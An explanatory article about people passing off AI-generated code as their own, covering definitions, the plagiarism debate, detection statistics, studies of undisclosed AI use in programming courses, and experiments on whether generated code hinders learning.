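# AI-generated code passed off as one's own work: learning, hiring, detection and disclosure

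## What counts as passing off generated code as one's own

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write working computer programs on request. The person who asked for a program can then present it as their own work, whether or not they could have written it or can explain it. *Generated code* is code that a model wrote, wholly or mostly, at a person's request. *Passing off* generated code means presenting it as one's own unaided work, either by saying so or by staying silent where the recipient expects disclosure. *Disclosure* is a statement of which AI tool the person used and for what.

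The practice matters most to people who treat code as evidence about its author. These include teachers marking homework, employers setting programming tests, and maintainers of software projects, who review changes that other people submit and decide which to accept.

### One function, three recipients

Suppose a model writes a twenty-line function that sorts a list of records by date. A student submits it as homework, a job applicant submits it in a take-home test, and a volunteer contributes it to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. None of them mentions the model. The code is identical in all three cases, but the recipients draw different conclusions from it.

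The teacher does not need the function a student submits, since many correct versions already exist. Chemeketa Community College's *Using AI Appropriately*, a policy for programming students, says the goal in a computing course is the knowledge and skill needed to solve a problem, never the solution itself. So the teacher takes the submission to mean that the student has practised and can now write such a function alone.

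A recruiter doesn't need the code that an applicant writes for a test. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to complete take-home tests without Claude, the company's AI model, unless told otherwise, because the company wants to assess their own skills. A recruiter who relies on that rule believes the applicant could do similar work on a different problem.

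Unlike a teacher or an interviewer, a maintainer wants the code itself. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* does not ban generated code, but it requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If a contributor doesn't mention using a tool, the maintainer assumes that a person wrote the code and can answer questions when it breaks.

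In each case the finished program serves as a signal from which the reader infers a skill they cannot observe. Michael Kölling, a computing educator, said in an interview for *The Robots are Here* (2023), the report of a working group on computing education, that teachers accept written work as a proxy for intellectual achievement and that the new tools have removed the connection between the two.

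### Where the code comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, given the request and the text so far. The software around it picks one, usually with some deliberate randomness, and the step repeats. Code is text, so a model trained on enough of it can continue an English request with a program. Denny, Prather and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*, describe an early example, Codex, which OpenAI built by further training GPT-3 on 159 gigabytes of code from more than 50 million public projects. When they gave Codex variants of one classic beginners' exercise 350 times, it returned programs with varied structures, so two students who type the same request may get different programs.

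A coding agent puts such a model in a loop. The model proposes a change, and the surrounding software saves it to the project's files, runs the tests, and sends any error messages back to the model for another attempt. The person may type one sentence at the start and not look at anything until the end.

Programmers were handing over other people's code long before AI could generate it. They build on libraries of ready-made functions and copy answers from forums. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, surveyed 122 developers who used Stack Overflow, the largest such forum. Some 79 per cent had copied or adapted a snippet within the past month, and about half gave no reference the last time they did it, although the forum's licence requires one. Open-source licences make reuse lawful. Permissive licences let a company put the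 code into a closed product, while copyleft licences require anyone who publishes a modified version to share it on compatible terms.

The trouble with the sorting function can't simply be that somebody or something else wrote it. Somebody else also wrote the library's sort routine, and a maintainer might well ask why the contributor hadn't called that instead.

### Four complaints

People who object to undisclosed generated code may be making any of four complaints, and someone can be guilty of one but not the others.

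**Forbidden help** is help that breaks the rules of the task. *The Robots are Here* classes students' misuse of AI this way, as the use of "unauthorised resources", and compares it with a calculus student using a calculator to solve a differential equation when the assessment bars calculators. The same calculator would be acceptable in a data-analysis project. Because the breach depends on the rules of the assignment, the working group wants teachers to write any restriction into it. Admitting to forbidden help does not make it acceptable. *PasteTrace* (2025), which presents a plagiarism detector for beginners' courses, rejects the defence that a student "cited" the copied code, because such courses teach students to write code.

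**Misrepresented ability** doesn't require breaking a rule. An applicant who fills a portfolio with programs they cannot explain has misled the employer even if nobody mentioned AI. The submitter's understanding matters a great deal here. The 57 instructors surveyed by the working group broadly agreed that generating a whole assignment is unethical if the student doesn't understand the result, but they split roughly in half over a student who understands it fully. Those who accepted the second case seem to care about whether the student has the skill, and not much about who wrote the code.

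A contributor who breaks no rule and understands every line can still be criticized for an **unnamed tool**, because the recipient wanted to know about it. Under the kernel's guidelines, contributors should say which tools they used and on which parts, and include the prompts if a few short ones produced most of the code. Reviewers have limited time, and a maintainer who isn't told that a chatbot wrote a function can't take that into account when deciding whether to test it harder, put it lower in the queue or refuse it.

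The last complaint, **uncredited people**, comes from someone outside the exchange. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine scholars who use ChatGPT to draft a paragraph that closely matches an obscure 1975 paper by Smith, whom they have never read. The scholars may receive credit they did not earn, and Smith may lose credit she is owed. Disclosing the use of ChatGPT addresses only the first problem. The law professors Lemley and Ouellette (2025), in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, likewise doubt that disclosure will satisfy people whose ideas a model copied. Code can also raise a legal problem, since open-source licences typically require credit and a model can repeat licensed code without its user knowing. But Earp and colleagues concede that a model might arrive at Smith's argument by chance, and that much of what models produce is too generic to trace to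 anyone. That is almost certainly true of twenty lines of code that sort records by date.

A contributor who understands a generated function would only need to add a sentence to the patch saying that it was generated. The same disclosure would not be enough for a student who was supposed to write the function.

### The dispute over the word "plagiarism"

Some critics argue that "plagiarism" is the wrong word because no person's work has been taken. The US Office of Research Integrity defines plagiarism as taking another *person's* ideas, processes, results or words without credit, and an August 2026 opinion piece in eCampus News uses that definition to argue that a student can cheat with AI without plagiarising anyone. *The Robots are Here* goes further by asking who the author of generated work is. Its working group considered three candidates: the people who wrote the training data, the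 software, and the user. It rejected the first because human writers also read earlier work and make something new from it, and it set aside verbatim repetition as extremely rare. It rejected the software because academic publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors, since a tool cannot take responsibility. The remaining candidate is the user, who on this view has neither plagiarised nor paid a stranger to do the work.

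Faerber (2026), in *Plagiarism, theft, and truth*, argues that passing off AI output as one's own is plagiarism even though nobody has stolen anything. If GPT-4 had written one paragraph of his article, he says, readers would trust it because they mistakenly believed he wrote it. He argues that ownership cannot explain what is wrong with this. If ownership were what mattered, OpenAI's staff could sign their names to output they owned without doing anything wrong, even though their readers would be just as misled. A short essay from the Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, also argues that the dishonesty lies in claiming work you did not do, whoever or whatever did it.

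In *Automated plagiarism*, Martin (2026) points out that people rarely complain when politicians read out speeches written by their staff or celebrities sign books written by ghostwriters. He calls this institutionalised plagiarism and notes that paying the ghostwriter does not change that, since nobody excuses a student who buys an essay because the essay mill paid its employees. One plausible reason for the difference is that few people listen to a speech to find out whether the politician can write one, while a teacher reads homework to find out what the student can do.

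Frye (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Aspirational Attribution* that crediting sources should be voluntary because nobody has produced evidence that requiring it leads to more or better scholarship. Even if that is right for scholarship, it hardly applies to marking homework, where the teacher wants to know who wrote the sorting function whether or not attribution leads to more or better code.

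The view that the wrong lies in deceiving the reader is the better one, and the working group's argument against it has a gap. Publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors in order to settle who is responsible for errors, but a person can take responsibility for code without having the skill to write it. In most cases the disagreement matters little, since both sides would penalise a student who used a model against the rules. It matters when a course has no rule about AI. If the offence is using an unauthorised resource, an instructor who never restricted the tool has a weak case. Under a definition like the one in the University of Oxford's *Plagiarism*, which covers unacknowledged AI-generated material unless the university has authorised its use beforehand, a student who doesn't disclose the use commits an offence even if the course has no rule.

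### Compilers and autocomplete

Most programmers write in a language such as C or Java, and a compiler translates their work into machine code. They don't read that code or apologise for not having written it. Advocates of AI coding tools often present the model as the next step after the compiler. *The New Compiler Stack (2026)*, a survey of work that combines AI models with compilers, describes a model that turns a description into a program as "the ultimate compiler front-end". If that is right, the prompt is the real program, and programmers don't need to disclose that a model generated the code.

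The security firm Trail of Bits repeatedly heard models compared to compilers at an industry conference. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), the firm responds that a compiler preserves the meaning of what the programmer wrote, whereas a model has to guess at it. Its engineer asked three leading models to translate into Python a one-line C function that adds 1 to a whole number. All three returned the obvious Python, which changed the meaning. In C, the result is undefined if the number gets too large for its allotted space, while in Python the number just gets bigger. No translator could have got this exactly right without knowing what the original programmer expected to happen at the limit.

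Trail of Bits also blames randomness, since the same prompt can yield different code each time, but that part of the case is weaker. The blogger isaacvando points out in *Nondeterminism's not the problem* that a compiler that chose at random which processor register holds each value would still be useful, and that a model with its randomness switched off would still need checking. The important difference is that a programming language, unlike a prompt, has a defined meaning. The Java specification, for example, takes 892 pages to define what a given program will do.

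*Djinnlang* (2026) shows what it would take to close the gap between what a programmer specifies and what the program does. The programmer writes a specification in a language that permits no ambiguity, and a model writes the implementation. A verifier checks the code against the specification and returns any errors to the model. Only code that passes reaches an ordinary compiler. Someone who writes such a specification has decided what the program does, whereas someone who typed "sort these by date" has not decided how to handle records with no date or with the same date. The model's code fills in those decisions, and a reader will credit them to the submitter. Better models won't change this, because the request leaves those decisions out.

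The comparison is also weak because even a real compiler can be the wrong tool. Programmers needn't mention their compilers because every reader assumes they used one, but a student on an assembly-language course who writes the exercise in C and submits the compiler's output has clearly passed off work. The same applies to calculators. Dan Garcia, another teacher the working group interviewed, said that schools neither stopped teaching long division when calculators arrived nor let children use them while learning it.

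Autocomplete is harder to classify because there is no sharp boundary between it and code generation. Code editors have long offered to finish a half-typed name, and Denny and colleagues note that suggestions from Copilot, an AI plug-in, can look much the same on screen. When Gilbert (2025) proposed that kernel contributors disclose automatically generated code, another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, objected that the project had always accepted plenty of it without any label. The kernel's guidelines base disclosure on how much meaningful content a tool created, whether or not the tool involves AI. They exempt completing a name, filling in common boilerplate and reformatting, but not a chatbot's new function for sorting list entries or a fix suggested by one of the project's older checking scripts. Martin adds a useful test for prose: people never had to credit a friend for correcting their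 spelling, so they don't need to credit a spellchecker.

### How much a clue is worth

Someone who suspects undisclosed use of a model usually has only clues, such as an uncharacteristic style or the result of a detector, a program that predicts from the code alone whether a model wrote it. Three quantities determine how strongly a clue supports the suspicion. In a course with 250 submissions, for example, 50 might be generated and 200 the students' own work.

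The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written submissions that a detector wrongly flags. If it flags 4 of 200 human-written submissions, the rate is 2 per cent. This is different from the chance that a flagged student is innocent, though the two are easily confused.

The *base rate* is the share of all submissions that are generated, here 50 out of 250, or 20 per cent. In a real course, the teacher has to estimate it.

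The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often a clue turns up in generated code than in human-written code. If the detector flags 40 of the 50 generated submissions (80 per cent) and 2 per cent of the honest ones, the ratio is 80 ÷ 2 = 40. A clue with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both kinds of code, so it can't help tell them apart, however suspicious it looks.

The quantities combine by multiplication:

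odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Before the detector runs, the odds that a given submission is generated are 50 to 200, or 1 to 4. A flag multiplies those odds by 40, giving 10 to 1, which matches the 40 correct flags and 4 false ones. If the same detector checks 1,000 job applications of which only 10 contain generated code, it flags 8 of those 10 and about 20 of the 990 honest ones, so a flagged applicant is probably innocent.

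## Undisclosed use in programming courses and what exam results show

To use the odds formula, a teacher needs a base rate, which nobody can count directly. Researchers have instead surveyed students, searched homework for signs of AI use, and compared homework with proctored exams, which students take under supervision and without outside help. Their estimates range from about a tenth of a class to nearly half.

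### What students admit

Delphino (2025), in *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, sent an anonymous survey to a class of about 120 in Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science. To avoid a blunt yes-or-no question, it asked how many times students had used AI tools to generate code for an assignment when the professor did not allow it. Of the 49 who gave usable answers, 14 (just over 28 per cent) said they had done so at least once. The share for the whole class could be anywhere from about 12 per cent, if none of the other 71 or so students had done it, to about 71 per cent, if all of them had.

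The question also covers many lesser uses than handing in a generated program, since most respondents who used AI tools used them to fix bugs. The only student who agreed to an interview had used ChatGPT to fit code into the structure that the automatic marker expected, and hadn't disclosed it, "mostly because there was no policy".

Surveys about AI use in general give much higher figures. *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess* (Goodman, 2026) reports on a survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, in which the share of students using AI tools to help with assessments rose from 53 per cent in late 2023 to 94 per cent in late 2025. The survey covers every subject, and much of the help may be legitimate. Some students also disagree with their teachers about what is legitimate. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative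 AI* (2025), a review of research on computing education, cites a survey of 70 students in which 41 per cent thought it acceptable to get assignment solutions from ChatGPT and 20 per cent thought it acceptable to get exam answers from it.

De Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education*, surveyed 116 undergraduates about times they had used a model in ways they themselves considered inappropriate. The students reported doing so mostly in programming assignments and routine coursework, often when they were short of time or the rules were unclear, and less often in exams. The researchers recruited only people who already used these tools for coursework, so the survey can't measure how common the practice is.

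Students cheated in computing courses before ChatGPT. Delphino cites a 2003 survey in which almost 80 per cent of about 500 computing undergraduates admitted to cheating in some way.

Official misconduct figures are lower than most survey figures. In one introductory C++ course with about 350 students, staff cited roughly 10 to 15 per cent for copying directly from language models. Such counts miss students who copied without leaving clear evidence, so they are better treated as minimums than as estimates.

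### How Purdue scored six years of homework

The highest estimate for a single course comes from Purdue University. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores homework in a large C programming course there. Students write their code on a university server, which saves a commit, a dated copy of the code, each time they compile and test it. Argus can therefore use the way a student's code developed as well as its final form.

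The score counts language features that the course has not taught and the task does not need. For example, inline functions save a little running time in large professional projects, so models trained on such projects often write them, but they have no benefit in a homework exercise. Argus also counts departures from the course's style and odd comments, including ones that name an AI model, which students sometimes paste in by accident. The rest of the score comes from timing. Students gain points for bursts, which are commits that add at least 30 new lines at 15 or more a minute, and for finishing the whole assignment in far less time than its size would suggest.

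To set the weights, staff gave old assignments to current AI models and noted which features appeared in the answers. Argus then adjusts for the class by subtracting the 10th-percentile count for each feature and giving less weight to features that many students share, so features that the assignment calls for no longer count.

Racovan and colleagues ran Argus on 3,893 student-semesters (one student taking the course once) from six spring offerings with the same instructor. They then compared each student's average score with their marks in written, closed-book exams.

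| Spring semester | Mean Argus score | Correlation with exam marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 (first midterm only) |
| 2022 | 0.5 | about zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | about zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that exam marks fell in a perfectly straight line as scores rose, and 0 would mean no straight-line trend. Squaring −0.54 gives 0.29, so the score accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in exam marks in 2026. Hardly anyone had a high score early on, so scores varied too little for the near-zero correlations to show that copying was harmless then.

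ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the low means for 2020 and 2022 are good evidence that ordinary student code seldom scores highly. They are weaker evidence about unusual students. The highest scores in earlier offerings were 40 to 45, more than three times the 2026 average. The steepness of the rise is also uncertain, because staff chose the features by looking at the output of recent models. Students who used older models in 2023 or 2024 may have scored too low if those models wrote code differently.

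In spring 2026 staff also reviewed by hand the 300 students with the highest overall scores, plus anyone in the top 150 on a single assignment. Three reviewers judged each case separately, then met to agree on it, and gave students what the paper calls "extreme benefit of the doubt". The median review took about a minute and a half. The reviewers flagged 267 of the 584 students who had sat the first midterm, or 45.7 per cent. They cleared only four of the top 150. Some of these four had pasted text from the assignment sheet, which looked like a burst, and others used untaught features so consistently that they had probably programmed before.

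The 45.7 per cent figure could be too high or too low. The reviewers looked only at high scorers, so nobody examined the code of many of the 317 unflagged students. The reviewers also relied on Argus's ranking and highlighted evidence, so their verdicts are not an independent check on it. Racovan and colleagues did not test the procedure on programs whose origin they knew. They also didn't review students from the years before ChatGPT, which would have shown how often careful reviewers flag people who cannot have used a chatbot.

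Even so, Purdue's figure is well above the 28 per cent who admitted prohibited use at Georgia Tech, even though the Georgia Tech question covered any assignment on any course. Some of the difference is probably due to timing, since Purdue's mean score nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026. Some may be due to students' reluctance to admit prohibited use. Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), who have surveyed students on a Carnegie Mellon course about their use of models since 2023, warn in *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* that students have a reason to under-report when an honest answer may amount to a confession.

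### From classmates' code to models' code

Some students now use AI to generate homework they would once have copied from classmates or websites. Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI*, documented the beginning of this shift at the University of Illinois. They compared 550 students who took a beginners' Python course in autumn 2022 with 433 who took it the following spring under the same instructor. In the spring, some students finished remarkably fast. One student read a question and produced a seven-line program in 17 seconds.

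The researchers looked for four markers in correct homework answers: syntax the course had not taught, any comments, unrequested print statements, and code outside the required function. In the spring, the first two became more common and the other two became rarer. ChatGPT's answers likewise had more comments and less stray code than answers from homework sites such as Chegg, which suggests that many students had switched from those sites to ChatGPT. Copying overall rose only modestly, by about 0.43 standard deviations. Some students were already removing one of the markers by resubmitting the same code without its comments.

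Unlike the Purdue team, Chen and colleagues tested their markers on answers of known origin, and found at least one marker in about 85 per cent of the answers they took from ChatGPT and the homework sites. In the proctored exams, where students had access to neither source, they found markers about a tenth as often as in homework. This gives an estimate that one in ten marked homework answers may be the student's own. Chen and colleagues call this a false positive rate of about 10 per cent, but the false positive rate would be the share of all exam answers that carried a marker, which is much smaller.

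Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino (2026), in *The Clash of Codes*, found a larger change on a Python course at a Dutch university. They used JPlag, a program that measures how similar two pieces of code are, to check 1,614 submissions from the 2022 and 2024 classes on the same three assignments. On the second assignment, the share of submissions that completely matched another student's fell from 61 per cent in 2022 to 1.3 per cent in 2024. At Purdue in 2026, staff using a comparable tool found only two or three suspicious pairs of students per assignment, far fewer than in earlier years.

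The Dutch students seem to have stopped copying from each other, but there is little evidence that they started copying from chatbots instead. Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues compared the 2024 submissions with answers they had generated with ChatGPT and Gemini. On the second assignment, where matching submissions had almost disappeared, the median similarity to the closer AI answer was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.64 on the first assignment and 0.51 on the third. Students may still have used generated code on the second assignment, because a model's answers vary. The higher figures don't establish that they used it on the others, since the first assignment was basic arithmetic, which leaves little room for variety, and the researchers did not make the same comparison for 2022.

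On the Dutch students' second assignment, 10.8 per cent of the 2024 submissions contained syntax errors that stopped Python from reading them, compared with 15.8 per cent in 2022, a difference that could be chance. Chatbots rarely make errors like that in short programs, so the students who submitted those files had probably typed at least part of the code themselves or broken code that had worked.

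### Homework marks that cannot fall

In some courses, students' code has changed a great deal while their marks have stayed almost the same. The Carnegie Mellon course, a demanding cloud computing course taken mostly by graduate students, bans AI help on individual projects. Zhang and colleagues studied one task that had stayed essentially the same for ten semesters, five before ChatGPT and five after, with 721 enrolments and 2,066 submissions. They measured edit distance, the number of lines that changed from one submission to the next. The average almost tripled between autumn 2022 and spring 2025, and final programs grew longer. This is consistent with students pasting in generated code, because a model asked for a small correction often rewrites code it wasn't asked to change.

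Nearly everyone got full marks on the task in almost every semester, so its scores can't show whether students were learning less. Zhang and colleagues found that students who made larger edits scored slightly lower across their individual projects, with a correlation of −0.16, but the same pattern existed before ChatGPT. Because the task stayed the same, students could also have passed solutions down from one class to the next, which the researchers acknowledge they could not rule out.

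The clearest contrary evidence has a similar problem. In *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 248 students across three offerings of a Python course in Japan that gave everyone a chatbot. Average assignment marks were between 96 and 98 out of 100 in all three years, and 96.5 in an earlier class of 39 without that access. Final grades were also similar. However, students could resubmit their programs until they passed every test, so a student who learnt little could still get full marks. Ma and colleagues did not report results from an exam without AI.

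Their chat logs are stronger evidence than their marks. In 2023, about 43 per cent of the sampled requests asked the chatbot to write or complete code. That share fell to 8 per cent in 2024, when over half the requests asked it to check code, and rose to 17 per cent in 2025. So students with open access to a model don't necessarily use it to do the whole exercise. However, these students knew the university was logging the conversations, and they could have used a different chatbot for requests they wanted to hide.

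*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory course that let students use AI but interviewed them about their code. Students pasted larger blocks of code than an earlier class had, yet scored about 2 per cent higher on the first exam than previous classes. This shows that more pasting need not mean lower exam marks, but the result can't be credited to any one change because the course had also moved to a flipped format, in which students study the material before class.

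Grades across a whole university show a different pattern, though the evidence is mostly about essays. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a Texas research university between 2018 and 2025. He used each course's syllabus from autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT, to calculate what share of the required tasks were writing or coding. He then compared how grades changed in courses with more and fewer of these tasks, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes the effect of anything that raised grades in all courses at once. He reports that the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in the courses with more writing and coding.

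That headline figure is the estimated difference between a course made up entirely of writing and coding and a course with none. The average course had 24 per cent, which implies a rise of about 3 points. The rise was concentrated in courses where homework counted for more than 30 per cent of the grade. The estimate for those courses was 16 points higher than for the others, where exposure made almost no difference. If students had simply been learning more with AI's help, grades should have risen in exam-heavy courses too.

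Chirikov's data are weak evidence about programming, because only about 7 per cent of the courses had any coding tasks. When he counted coding alone, the estimate dropped to 3 points with a standard error of 13, which is compatible with a large rise, a large fall or no change. He is cautious about interpreting grades in either direction, and told Times Higher Education, in *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026), that flat grades don't mean an assessment is valid. The steady marks in Japan are an example of this.

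### Exam marks of students who copied

Results from exams taken without AI are harder to dismiss. At Purdue in 2026, flagged students averaged 61.9 per cent across the three exams, while the rest averaged 73.5. Marks tended to fall as reviewers flagged more of a student's assignments, from an average of 69.4 per cent for students with one flagged assignment to 65.0 for those with two and 59.0 for those with five. Students who dropped out after the first midterm had an average Argus score of 19.5, against 11.4 for those who stayed. At the University of Delaware, Dove built a similar indicator from time spent on homework, sudden large changes and suspicious characters in the code, described in *Supporting CS1 Students in the Age of Generative AI*. More students had both a high indicator and low exam marks after GPT-5 was released.

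Chen and colleagues went a step further at Illinois by allowing for how good the students were to begin with. They fitted this equation to each semester's results:

final exam = α + β × first exam − γ × share of homework answers with a marker

γ is the number of percentage points that a student would lose if every homework answer after the first exam carried a marker. It was 47 in autumn 2022 and 36 in spring 2023. A student with markers on a quarter of their answers would score about 12 points lower in autumn, or 9 in spring, than a classmate who had the same first-exam mark and no markers. The difference between 47 and 36 could be due to chance, so the study is not evidence that copying from ChatGPT hurt students more than copying from Chegg. Chen and colleagues point out that both figures are probably too high, because the markers miss some copied answers and the regression attributes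 the whole loss to the marked ones.

### Weaker students or less learning

Purdue's gap of 11.6 points could arise even if copying did no harm. In a hypothetical class of 584 students, 308 would score 80 per cent in the exams and 276 would score 55, whether or not they copied their homework. If 74 of the stronger students and 193 of the weaker ones handed in generated code, the copiers would average 61.9 per cent and everyone else 73.5, exactly as at Purdue. The steady decline in scores with the number of flagged assignments could have the same cause, since the weakest students might also copy most often.

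One detail in the Purdue results supports this reading. Argus scores averaged over all 13 assignments correlated almost as strongly with the first midterm (−0.518) as with the second (−0.522). Copying on homework handed in after the first midterm can't have lowered marks on that exam. Either the students who copied were already behind, or copying harmed their learning mostly in the first few weeks.

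Other details suggest that the flags didn't merely sort an ordinary class into stronger and weaker students. If they had, the class average should have stayed the same and the unflagged students should have done unusually well. The two groups together averaged about 68 per cent in 2026. The unflagged students averaged 73.5, almost the same as the 73.6 for all students with an Argus score of 0 to 4 across the six years, most of whom took the course when high scores were rare. So the flagged students seem to have done worse without the others doing any better. Exams and intakes vary from year to year, though, and a difference of five points could have other causes.

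The Illinois equation deals with part of the problem by comparing students who started at the same level, but it can't account for what happens later. The first exam came in the sixth week, before the harder material, and a student who took on extra shifts in week eight might both copy more and revise less. De Souza Santos and colleagues' respondents often copied when they were short of time, and a shortage of time would lower exam marks even without copying.

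A better test is to follow the same pupils before and after they start using AI. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) did this with 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county, comparing changes in marks between pupils who took up AI and pupils who never did. After six months, the adopters' homework marks had risen by 18 per cent and their closed-book exam marks had fallen by 20 per cent. Most of the fall in exam marks was among pupils who finished their homework unusually quickly and got high marks for it. Those who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

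Each pupil's marks are measured against their own earlier ones, so pupils who were always weak can't explain that result, but pupils who lost interest in school and turned to AI in the same month could. The pupils also reported for themselves when they had started using AI, in some cases years later, and none of the nine subjects was programming. Still, this is stronger evidence that copying homework reduces learning than anything from the programming courses, where researchers compared different students with one another. Controlled experiments can avoid this problem because the researchers decide who has access to a model. In one such experiment, reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), students with ChatGPT wrote better code but remembered less of the material.

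Together, the exam results make it likely that programming students learn less when they copy. They don't show how much of Purdue's 11.6-point gap is due to copying, and the first-midterm result suggests that a fair part of the gap was there early on.

### Using an exam mark to confirm a flag

Racovan and colleagues present the link between Argus scores and exam marks as validation of Argus. The link shows that high scores identify struggling students, which is useful to a teacher deciding whom to help. But it doesn't prove that those students used a chatbot, since a count of missed lectures would probably identify struggling students too.

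A low mark is only weak evidence that a particular student copied. In the imaginary class above, 193 of the 267 copiers got the lower mark, as did 83 of the 317 other students, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. If one student in five on some other course had copied, the same ratio would raise the probability that a student with a low mark had copied from 20% to about 41%, so the student would still be more likely to be innocent. A good mark does not clear a student either, since a capable student may have generated the homework to save time and revised properly before the exam.

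The code a student writes in an exam is better evidence of who wrote their homework than the exam mark is. If the homework is full of inline functions and the exam answers never contain one, that difference is directly relevant. Chen and colleagues compared homework and exams for a whole class and found markers of AI-generated code ten times as often in the homework. This comparison still calls for some caution, because people leave out comments and test code when they are short of time. Chen and colleagues advise against using the markers to judge an individual student, and add that students will learn to ask for code without them.

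## Whether generated code hinders learning to program

The exam results from Purdue and Illinois don't show how much copying itself harms learning. Several researchers have tried to measure this by randomly assigning who works with a model. Their results range from a large loss to no difference, with a gain in one experiment outside programming.

### What a finished answer removes

Suppose a beginner has to write a function that sorts records by date. She has to recall how to get the date out of a record and how to compare two dates. Her first attempt puts 10 March before 9 March. Eventually she works out that the program is comparing the dates as text, one character at a time, and that "1" comes before "9". She corrects it, and will probably think about whether she is comparing text or numbers the next time she sorts anything. If she asks a model instead, she gets a function that already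 compares the dates correctly, and she never learns about the problem.

Bergh and Vassar connect this to memory research, which has found that people often remember material longer if they had to retrieve or produce it themselves, even when that makes their immediate results worse. Working programmers used to learn this way without intending to. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes how a developer with a problem would search for answers, read explanations, weigh alternatives and write a fix they could justify. A developer who uses a coding agent can skip these steps.

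Cognitive load theory, which Bergh and Vassar also draw on, suggests that students can be spared some of this effort without harm, though. It holds that people learn through a limited working memory, so a beginner who spends twenty minutes hunting for a missing bracket has little room left to think about sorting. A model might help her learn by finding the bracket, but it could also write the whole function and leave her nothing to think about.

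### Shen and Tamkin's experiment

In the best-known test of this, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers, who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio. Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on one job while it waits for another. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete, correct solutions to both tasks.

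All 52 then took a 27-point quiz without AI. It covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors, but not writing code. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67, according to the summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, although the paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred such experiments.

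The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

The screen recordings fit the explanation based on practice. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some of the extra errors were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a function without telling the program to wait for it. Fixing that error requires learning something the quiz asked about. The two groups also differed most on the debugging questions. However, this part of the analysis was exploratory, and the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

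The pilot studies show how hard it is to keep AI out of the comparison group. In the first, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. An experiment that relies on participants' word will probably understate AI's harm, because some of the "no AI" group will have used it.

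### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin also sorted people in the AI group by what they did with the assistant.

| Pattern of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI again and again to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
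| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The people who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix their code scored lowest, below even those who never wrote any, and also took longest. They left the correcting to the assistant, and correcting may be where much of the learning happens. The result is surprising because teachers might reasonably consider debugging help milder than generating a whole program.

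The exact figures deserve little weight, since the top score is the average of two people. Nobody told participants how to use the assistant, so the patterns may also reflect what they already knew. Asking a good question about asynchronous programming takes some understanding of it, and someone who is lost can only paste in the error message. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the patterns don't establish cause.

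The 12 people in the bottom half of the table averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI. This doesn't show that thoughtful use of AI doesn't hinder learning, because the group without AI presumably included people who would have handed all the work to AI, and they will have pulled its average down. A fair comparison would be with the people in that group who would have asked AI thoughtful questions, but nobody knows who they were.

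### An old model, a short task and an early quiz

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke asks why the researchers chose GPT-4o when better models were available. He also points out that about half the AI group spent their time retyping the assistant's code by hand. When those people are excluded, he says, the AI users were 25 per cent faster. Both points are good reasons to distrust the finding that AI saved no significant time. They are much weaker reasons to doubt the finding about learning, because GPT-4o could already write both solutions in full and the people who retyped its code scored about the same as those who pasted it.

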